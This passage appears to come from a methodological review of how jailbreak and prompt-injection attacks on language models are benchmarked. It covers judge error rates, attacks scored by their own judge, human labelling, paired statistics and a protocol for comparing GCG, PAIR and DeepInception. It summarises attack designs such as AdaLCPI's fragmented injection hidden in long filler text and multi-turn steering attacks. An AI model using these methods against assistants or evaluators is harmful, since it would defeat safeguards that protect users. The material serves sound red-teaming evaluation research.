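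The other four attacks produced only one response per goal, so selection can't explain their results. DeepInception still scored 66%, 0% and 37%, depending on the judge. If the judges received the same responses, the judges alone caused that spread. The table doesn't show which attack is best, though, because the attacks also had different budgets.

### Many chances for a false positive

An attack that submits many responses for each goal gives the judge more chances to mark a failed response as a success. The formula for repeated attempts applies to these mistakes too. If the judge makes this mistake on each failed response with probability $f$, independently of the others, an attack that never succeeds still has a $1-(1-f)^K$ chance of being credited with at least one success in $K$ responses.

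Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that wrongly counts only 1% of failed responses as successes. An attack that never works would score 1% with one response per goal and 39.5% with 50. Beyer and colleagues advise evaluators to account for the judge's false-positive rate when assessing attacks that make many attempts, and to check those attacks' successes by hand.

A judge's mistakes are correlated in practice. If it marks a refusal as a failed attack once, it will probably do so again, so an attack that keeps getting the same reply gains little from repeated attempts. An attack that changes the language or style of its prompt each time draws more varied replies, so it is more likely to get one that the judge wrongly counts as a success.

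Repeated attempts also help the judge recognise real successes, because it needs to spot only one of several. Both error rates therefore change with the number of attempts, and rates measured on single responses don't describe a best-of-50 result. Evaluators need to check the judge on the final verdict for each goal, after selection.

A separate model can choose the response, so that the judge sees only one per goal. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested this in their repeat of the Generation Exploitation experiment, the success rate was only modestly lower than when the judge chose. But the separate model was trained in the same way as the judge, on different data from the same source. The two may therefore share many mistakes, so the small drop is weak evidence that selection did no harm.

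### Scoring an attack with its own guide

Suppose PAIR's judge reports a success on 80 of 100 goals, but only 60 of those 80 responses are real successes. If the same judge does the final scoring, it will pass all 80 again. A second judge that passes 95% of real successes and 10% of other responses would pass $57 + 2 = 59$. Using PAIR's judge for the final score would therefore favour PAIR over an attack that never consulted that judge, because PAIR could search for responses that the judge wrongly passes and the other attack could not.

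PAIR can keep its judge, but the evaluator should use a different one for the final score, as HarmBench's rules require. The two judges should also be trained differently, or the attack may find mistakes they share.

The practice is still common. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents an attack that unfolds over a long conversation, uses one judge both to give the attacker feedback and to decide whether the attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues disclose that they used Qwen3-30B to judge PAIR's attempts, to write PAP's prompts and to produce the final scores. PAP ranked seventh under keyword matching but first under Qwen3-30B, and its responses from Vicuna received the maximum score on all 50 requests. PAIR ranked only sixth under Qwen3-30B, so using the same model in the attack and as the final judge doesn't guarantee a high score. Still, PAP's first place is in doubt until someone scores the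 same responses with an unrelated judge.

### Adding more judges

*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 papers and found no agreement on how to judge whether an attack succeeded. Its software lets several judges vote on each response.

Majority voting works only if most of the judges are right. On Vicuna, keyword matching counted the low-resource-language attack as successful on all 50 goals, and the fine-tuned classifier counted it as successful on 40. A majority vote of Nguyen and colleagues' three judges on each goal would therefore have given the attack a success rate of at least 80%, even though many of those successes were only translations.

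Reporting each judge's results separately, as Beyer and colleagues recommend, is more informative because it shows which rankings depend on the judge. They ran ten attacks on 25 models and scored about 5.3 million responses with both HarmBench's classifier and a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge. The StrongREJECT judge consistently gave lower success rates. A constant difference would not have changed the rankings, but the difference varied between attacks and reached 25 points for some. Separate results don't show which judge is right, and Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for these responses.

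Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, tried to make verdicts depend less on the judge. They found that I-GCG's success rate ranged from 6% to 88% when they changed only the chat model used as the judge, not its instructions.

In their alternative, a model first reads only the response, without the original request, and works out what request its content would answer, ignoring anything the response repeats or refuses. A model then writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. In each of five comparisons, a model decides whether the reconstructed request, the decoy or neither asks for the same thing as the original. The attack succeeds if the reconstruction is chosen in at least three.

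With this method, the range for I-GCG fell from 82 points to 12. The method also had the lowest average error of those tested on two sets of human-labelled responses. But it misses real successes when a response is too incomplete to reveal the request, so it could penalise an attack that tends to elicit partial answers. Evaluators would still need to check its errors separately for each attack.

### Human labels for each attack

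*MetaBreak* (2025) shows a simple way to make such a check. For each attack, its researchers took 25 responses that the judge had marked as successes and 25 that it had marked as failures, and read all 50. An evaluator can use a sample like this to estimate the true success rate. If $R$ is the measured rate, $u$ the share of marked successes that are real, and $v$ the share of marked failures that were really successes, then

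$$\hat{a} = R\,u + (1-R)\,v.$$

Suppose a judge gives an attack an 80% success rate. A person checks 25 marked successes and 25 marked failures, and finds that 20 of the successes are real and 2 of the failures should have counted as successes. The corrected estimate is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.08 \approx 66\%$. With only 50 labels, its margin of error is about 13 points. The 100 checks that Beyer and colleagues suggest for each new attack would reduce it to about 9 points, and reducing it to 3 would take about 900. A hundred labels can therefore show that a judge fails badly on one attack, but they are too few to rank two attacks whose success rates differ by five points.

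Even modest differences in a judge's errors can change a conclusion. Beyer and colleagues re-examined an OpenAI study of two victim models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An automated judge classified o1 as resisting about 88% of jailbreaks and Claude 79%, a highly statistically significant difference. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The reviewers need a written definition of success, and they shouldn't know which attack produced each response. They can also make mistakes. When two annotators checked 80 responses, Gao found two cases where a refusal at the start had misled one of the annotators about the harmful content that followed.

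### Correcting for known error rates

If evaluators know a judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula for expected ASR to recover the true success rate:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{R-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, this correction turns both 60% and 46% back into 50%. The correction works only with separate error rates for each system or, in a comparison of attacks, for each attack. With the average rates for the two systems (a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%), the corrected figures would be 62% and 38%, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23.

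Published error rates are often averages of this sort. *ATTCK-R* estimates a false-positive rate of about 12% and a false-negative rate of about 15% from 279 conversations pooled over eight pairings of attacker and victim models. It concludes that the measured success rates are accurate to about 2.5 points and that every lead it reports is larger than that. By the formula above, these error rates shift the measured success rate by $12 - 27a$ points. The shift stays within 2.5 points only when the true success rate is between about 35% and 54%. The pooled sample also can't show whether the judge was more lenient towards some attacks than others.

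Gao proposes a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of marked successes that are real. HarmBench's classifier had a precision of 83.5% on 596 human-labelled responses, about 45% of which were harmful. But precision changes with the share of responses that are harmful. Gao's figures imply a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 16%, so an attack with a true success rate of 10% would have a measured rate of about 24%. Multiplying that by 83.5% gives 20%, twice the true rate, whereas the full formula gives 10%.

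Gao notes that the shortcut also fails for judges that miss many real successes. One of the chat models, Qwen2.5-7B, caught only 17% of real successes and counted about 1% of failures as successes. The full formula would divide by about 0.16, so an error of one point in the measured rate would become an error of about six points in the corrected rate. Replacing such a judge makes more sense than correcting its results.

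## Experimental designs that fix the environment and let the attacks differ

An evaluator who has fixed the environment and checked the judge still has to decide how to treat the attacks. Each of the four designs below supports a different claim.

| Design | What the evaluator runs | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Native runs | Every attack with all its own parts, in one environment | A as published beats B in this environment |
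| Native and harmonized runs | The native runs, then a second set with chosen settings made equal | A's lead does, or doesn't, survive equal settings |
| One-part change | One attack twice, with a single part replaced | That part matters, given the rest of the pipeline |
| Crossed parts | Every version of one part with every version of another | A part helps with these partners and not with those |

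### Native runs, with harmonized runs beside them

Fang et al. used the native design in Jailbreak Foundry's shared program. He et al. object that many such comparisons don't control for differences in resources, because sharing goals and a judge doesn't equalise them. Leaving these differences uncontrolled is acceptable when the claim is about attacks as published and the evaluator records the resources each attack used.

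Native runs seldom show why one attack beats another, because published pipelines differ in too many ways at once. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) broke five attacks into parts. All five steer the victim model gradually towards the goal over several turns of conversation.

| Attack | Judge guiding the attack | Overall strategy | Prompts written | Revision after a failure | What decides the next move |
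|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 5-point | Fixed | During the conversation | From the reply | Refusals |
| Chain of Attack | Yes or no | Fixed | Beforehand | From the reply | Similarity to the goal |
| ActorBreaker | 5-point | Generated | Beforehand | From the reply | Refusals |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Yes or no | Fixed | Beforehand | Interpolation | Refusals |
| X-Teaming | 5-point | Generated | During the conversation | TextGrad, an automatic prompt optimiser | Judge's score |

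No two of these attacks differ in only one column. The closest pairs, Crescendo with ActorBreaker and Chain of Attack with Foot-in-the-Door, differ in two. Attacks with the same entry in a column can still differ there, since two attacks may both have fixed strategies but not the same one.

Zhang and colleagues gave all five attacks the same limits on turns, retries, target calls and sampled strategies, and used 159 HarmBench requests as goals. They report that controlling these limits and the judge changed the ranking substantially, and that some attacks lost much of their advantage when they could search less.

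A harmonized run is most useful when reported alongside the native one. If attack A leads in both, unequal settings can't fully explain its lead. If A leads only in the native run, the settings the evaluator equalized probably account for the lead, although the harmonized settings may also have suited A poorly.

Xiu and colleagues compared DJA with four earlier attacks by running each for 300 steps, and their appendix lists the changes this required. I-GCG normally runs for 500 steps, AdvPrefix for 1,000 and COLD-Attack for 2,000. COLD-Attack also adds random noise on a schedule tied to the length of the run, so they shortened the schedule in proportion and did not change the weights in its objective.

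That is careful work, but they published no native runs for these three attacks on the same goals. COLD-Attack succeeded on 13% of goals with Qwen2.5, and readers can't tell how much of its weakness comes from losing 1,700 steps. They give both kinds of result only for DJA, the attack that lost least from the limit. Its success rate was 100% without a limit on rounds and 98% to 100% with one.

### Forty-five sets of instructions

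Companies and public bodies often red-team AI systems, deliberately attacking them to find out what harm they can do. They give the people or programs carrying out the attacks written instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that these instructions range from a single line to more than 500 words. They then tested whether the instructions change the results.

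The researchers took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each one for three domains of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. The same attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them with PAIR. The seed, decoding settings and judge stayed the same throughout. Testing five open models as victims brought the total to 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

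| Property of the instructions | Success rates |
|---|---|
| How precisely they name the harm | Domain only 18.3%, subdomain 16.1%, one specific harm 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when they used a leading commercial model as the attacker and when they used it as a victim. The results are good evidence that two red-teaming exercises with different instructions aren't comparable, even if they use the same attack algorithm, but weaker evidence about which property of the instructions matters.

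The precision of the instructions affects what the attacker asks for as well as how it asks. For physical harm, the least precise instructions name only the domain, while the most precise call for directions for making a particular poison. Against GLM-5.2, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the least precise instructions to 5.3% with the most precise, probably because the model has strong safeguards on that subject. Under the rule that goals belong to the environment, this experiment changed the environment along with the instructions. Giving every instruction set the same list of goals would have isolated the effect of the wording.

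The same issue affects their estimate of how much instructions matter overall. In their statistical model, a typical change of harm domain shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of victim model by 1.31. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the system it tests. That is useful for planning an exercise, but much of the effect of harm domain may come from some harms being easier to elicit than others.

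Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign examples, definitions or length experimentally. Examples and definitions came with the five source texts, so anything else that distinguishes the texts with examples could explain the 7-point gap. Having 20,812 results doesn't help much when there are only five texts. The finding on length is also fragile, because long instructions did slightly better than short ones in the raw figures but clearly worse after adjustment for the source text, the domain, the victim and the other properties in the table.

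### An injection in pieces

*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only one part. Its prompt-injection attack, AdaLCPI, splits the planted instruction into two fragments inside a long document and adds a cue for the assistant to combine them. A search then revises the fragments and the cue based on how the assistant behaves.

The baseline for AdaLCPI was an adapted version of Trojan Hippo, an earlier attack on assistants' stored memory. It used the same search, scoring and written feedback as AdaLCPI but kept the planted instruction whole. Each attack could run the assistant up to 129 times on each of 81 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's objective, spread across email, GitHub and Slack.

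AdaLCPI succeeded on 61.4% of combinations on average over seven victim models, and the baseline on 32.8%. AdaLCPI led on every model, but its lead varied widely. On Qwen-3.6-27B it succeeded on 71.6% of combinations and the baseline on 9.9%, while on GPT-4.1 it led by one combination out of 81.

AdaLCPI also had 8,000 tokens of filler text around its fragments, while the baseline had none, so this comparison doesn't quite isolate how the attack represents the instruction, although Lee and colleagues say in their appendix that it does. To address this, they ran all four combinations of instruction and filler, with a separate search for each. The table gives average success rates on the four models where AdaLCPI had gained most.

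| | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Fragments and cue | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Fragmenting the instruction adds 50 points with 8,000 tokens of filler but removes every success without filler. Starting from the baseline, an evaluator who changed only the representation would have concluded that fragmenting ruins the attack, and one who changed only the filler would have found that it makes little difference. Changing one part therefore supports a claim only about the pipeline the evaluator changed.

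The 50 points probably overstate the effect on other models, since Lee and colleagues ran this test only on four models where the gains were already large. AdaLCPI's lead over the original baseline averaged 46 points on those four, compared with 29 points over all seven. Random variation in the search is a smaller concern, because when they repeated both attacks on the same four models with three random seeds, the success rates had standard deviations of 0.7 to 5.8 points.

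The attacks had equal numbers of runs, but the assistant had to read about a million more tokens for one of them, because each of its 129 runs included 8,000 tokens of filler. Lee and colleagues had also improved Trojan Hippo's search and moved it to a different setting, so the 32.8% isn't the success rate of the attack as published. Their experiment is strong evidence about fragmenting an instruction in a long document, but it can't be used to rank the two published attacks.

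They also ran a fixed version with fragments and filler but no search, which succeeded on 5.1% of combinations, compared with 61.4% for the adaptive version. They attribute the difference to adapting the attack. Part of it may come from repetition, because the adaptive version had up to 129 runs and the fixed version presumably had one. Running the fixed version 129 times would show how much repetition contributes.

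### Crossing parts, and what to do when they won't separate

Lee and colleagues' four-way test is a small crossed design, and the contributions of its two parts can be calculated the same way as for searches and targets. The number of configurations in a crossed design grows quickly as parts are added. In the table of five conversational attacks, the columns have two, two, two, three and three different entries, so crossing them all would take 72 configurations. Starting from one attack and replacing a single entry at a time takes only eight, including the original.

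Zhang and colleagues mostly replaced one part of an attack at a time. They found that the way an attack writes its prompts accounts for most of the variation in success, while revision and the rule for choosing the next move account for less. They then combined strong parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming into a new attack, CrescendoX, which beat both on 19 of 21 victim models. This is a good check on one-part results, because parts that work well separately might not have worked together. An experiment can use fewer runs than full crossing by changing one part at a time and then crossing only the two that seem most likely to depend on each other, as filler and fragments do.

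Some parts can't be exchanged fairly. DJA's targets, for example, depend on its search. An evaluator could record the targets from one DJA run and give them to GCG, but they would suit the prompts DJA had reached, not GCG's. If GCG then did badly, the mismatch could be the cause.

There are still several ways to learn something from such an attack:

- The evaluator can exchange a larger unit, such as DJA's whole procedure for choosing targets.
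- They can switch a feature off. Running DJA with its first usable target frozen would show how much it gains from changing targets.
- They can remove a piece from a finished attack. Lee and colleagues removed the fragments from successful injections and left the cue, and every attack failed. With one fragment left in place, between 0% and 29.3% still worked, depending on the model and the setting.

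Removing a piece from a finished attack is a narrower test than rerunning the search without it. Lee and colleagues point out that their test measures how much the finished injection depends on each fragment, not how much the fragment helped the search. When none of these options is available, the evaluator should run the attack whole and make no claim about its parts.

### The budget of a union

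An attack often comes in several versions that succeed on different goals. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose two measures of how results vary across versions. If $S_v$ is the set of goals on which version $v$ succeeds, out of $n$ goals, then

$$\text{Union Coverage} = \frac{\big|\bigcup_v S_v\big|}{n}, \qquad \text{Variant Sensitivity} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

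Union Coverage is the share of goals that at least one version achieves. Variant Sensitivity is zero when every version does equally well and approaches one when a single version accounts for nearly all the successes.

The main example is PAIR with its three system-prompt templates, for role-play, logic and authority. Each template got one conversation per goal. On Mistral-7B, the authority template had the highest success rate after three rounds, at 69%, but at least one of the three templates succeeded on 88% of goals. On Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 75% and 93%.

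A defender should want to know the higher figure, because real attackers can try all three templates. But the union used up to nine target calls per goal, and the best template only three. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal's single-round results allow a comparison at the same number of target calls.

| Victim model | Best template, three rounds (3 calls) | All three templates, one round each (3 calls) | All three templates, three rounds each (9 calls) |
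|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 48% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 66% | 93% |

With three calls, staying with the best template works better than trying all three, but an attacker wouldn't know in advance which template was best. The average template reached 59% on Mistral and 67% on Qwen after three rounds, so on Qwen, staying with a template chosen at random would do about as well as trying all three.

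Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that the templates are complementary, meaning that they succeed on different goals. Some of that would happen by chance. After one round on Mistral, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of goals. If their successes were unrelated, the union would be

$$1 - (0.81 \times 0.83 \times 0.76) \approx 49\%,$$

and the observed union was 48%. After three rounds the same calculation gives 93%, against an observed 88%. Templates that really suited different goals should push the union above these figures. Some goals are probably hard for every template, which would pull it below them, so the match could hide a modest degree of specialisation. Running the authority template three times with different seeds, at nine calls per goal, would show whether three templates achieve more than three tries with one.

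The same caution applies to the other example, bijection learning. On Mistral-7B, the best of its 36 versions succeeded on 81% of goals and all 36 together succeeded on every goal, but the combined result used 36 replies per goal instead of one. Union Coverage never falls when an evaluator adds versions, so an attack with 36 documented versions has an advantage over one with three. Evaluators can correct for this by treating the union as a single attack that tries the versions in a stated order, and plotting its success against the number of target calls.

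### Paired results on shared goals

Running every attack on the same goals also makes the statistics more precise, if the analysis pairs the attacks' results on each goal. Suppose two attacks each run once on the same 200 goals, with these invented results.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 84 | 30 | 114 |
| A fails | 16 | 70 | 86 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A succeeds on 57% of goals and B on 50%. The 84 goals on which both succeed and the 70 on which both fail contribute nothing to the difference, which comes entirely from the other 46. Write $b = 30$ for A's successes alone and $c = 16$ for B's. The difference is

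$$\hat{d} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{30-16}{200} = 7 \text{ points},$$

and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{46-0.98}}{200} \approx 3.35 \text{ points}.$$

An approximate 95% interval is $7 \pm 1.96 \times 3.35$, or 0.4 to 13.6 points.

An analysis that ignores the pairing treats the two success rates as if they came from separate samples of goals. Its standard error is

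$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{200} + \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{200}} \approx 4.98 \text{ points},$$

which gives an interval of −2.8 to 16.8. The extra width allows for the possibility that one attack happened to get easier goals. That can't have happened here, because both attacks had the same goals. To reach the paired precision with separate samples, the evaluator would need about 440 goals for each attack. Drawing a separate interval around each attack's success rate and checking whether the two overlap wastes even more information.

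The paired result is still borderline. If each of the 46 disagreements were equally likely to favour either attack, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 16 would occur about 5.4% of the time, just over the usual 5% threshold. The calculation assumes that the goals are independent, so near-duplicates like those in AdvBench make the interval too narrow. If an attack prepares one suffix or one library for all the goals, the evaluator also has to repeat the preparation with different seeds to measure how much the success rate varies between preparations.

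Anyone can do a paired analysis later if the evaluator publishes the outcome for every goal. Success rates alone aren't enough, because rates of 57% and 50% could come from two attacks whose outcomes differ on as few as 14 goals or as many as 186. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal make the same point about Union Coverage, which depends on how the successes overlap.

### A protocol for GCG, PAIR and DeepInception

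These three attacks have little in common. Suppose a company offers an open model through its chat application. The attacker has downloaded the same weights to practise on and wants the company's service to comply with a single message. The main question is which attack, as published, succeeds most often under those conditions.

| Setting | Status | What the evaluator does | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
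| Victim model and precision | Fixed | Uses the version the company serves | The attacker can't change it |
| System prompt, chat template, input filter | Fixed | Copies the company's | The attacker can't change them |
| Sampling of the scored reply | Fixed | Uses the company's temperature | Users of the application can't set it |
| Goals | Fixed | Gives every attack HarmBench's 200 ordinary goals and counts a missing prompt as a failure | Shared goals allow paired analysis |
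| Scored replies | Fixed | Draws one new reply to one finished prompt per goal, and scores it whole | The attacker has one message |
| Final judge | Fixed | Chooses one that no attack consults, and checks 100 replies per attack by hand | Its errors may differ between attacks |
| Target | Native, then varied | Keeps GCG's usual phrase, then reruns GCG with selected openings | The target only guides the search, and the rerun measures its effect |
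| Prompt wording and helper models | Native | Keeps GCG's suffix, PAIR's instructions and attacker model, and DeepInception's frame | The attacker controls them |
| Decoding during the search | Native | Lets PAIR use temperature zero and 150-token replies on the downloaded copy | The attacker controls the copy |
| Stopping rule and choice of prompt | Native | Takes GCG's last suffix, PAIR's first success by its own judge, and DeepInception's only prompt | They are part of each attack |
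| Search budget | Native, then varied | Records GPU time, then lets PAIR continue for as long as GCG | The rerun tests whether GCG's longer search explains a lead |
| Other attack settings | Native, then varied | Uses published defaults, then repeats the comparison after equal tuning on separate goals | The defaults may suit older models |
| Random seed | Varied | Runs GCG and PAIR three times each | Both searches involve chance |

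The evaluator extends PAIR's time budget rather than cutting GCG's, because GCG could complete only a few steps in PAIR's usual time. DeepInception has no search to extend, so its result stays the same. GCG's rerun with selected openings supports a claim about GCG's targets, but the main ranking uses only the native runs.

Comparing three attacks in pairs takes three comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one shows a false lead. A simple correction replaces 1.96 with 2.39 in each interval. With the invented results above, the interval for A's 7-point lead would then be about −1 to 15 points. Excluding zero would take roughly 265 goals at the same rate of disagreement, more than the 200 in this protocol, so the evaluator should decide before running anything how small a lead they need to detect.
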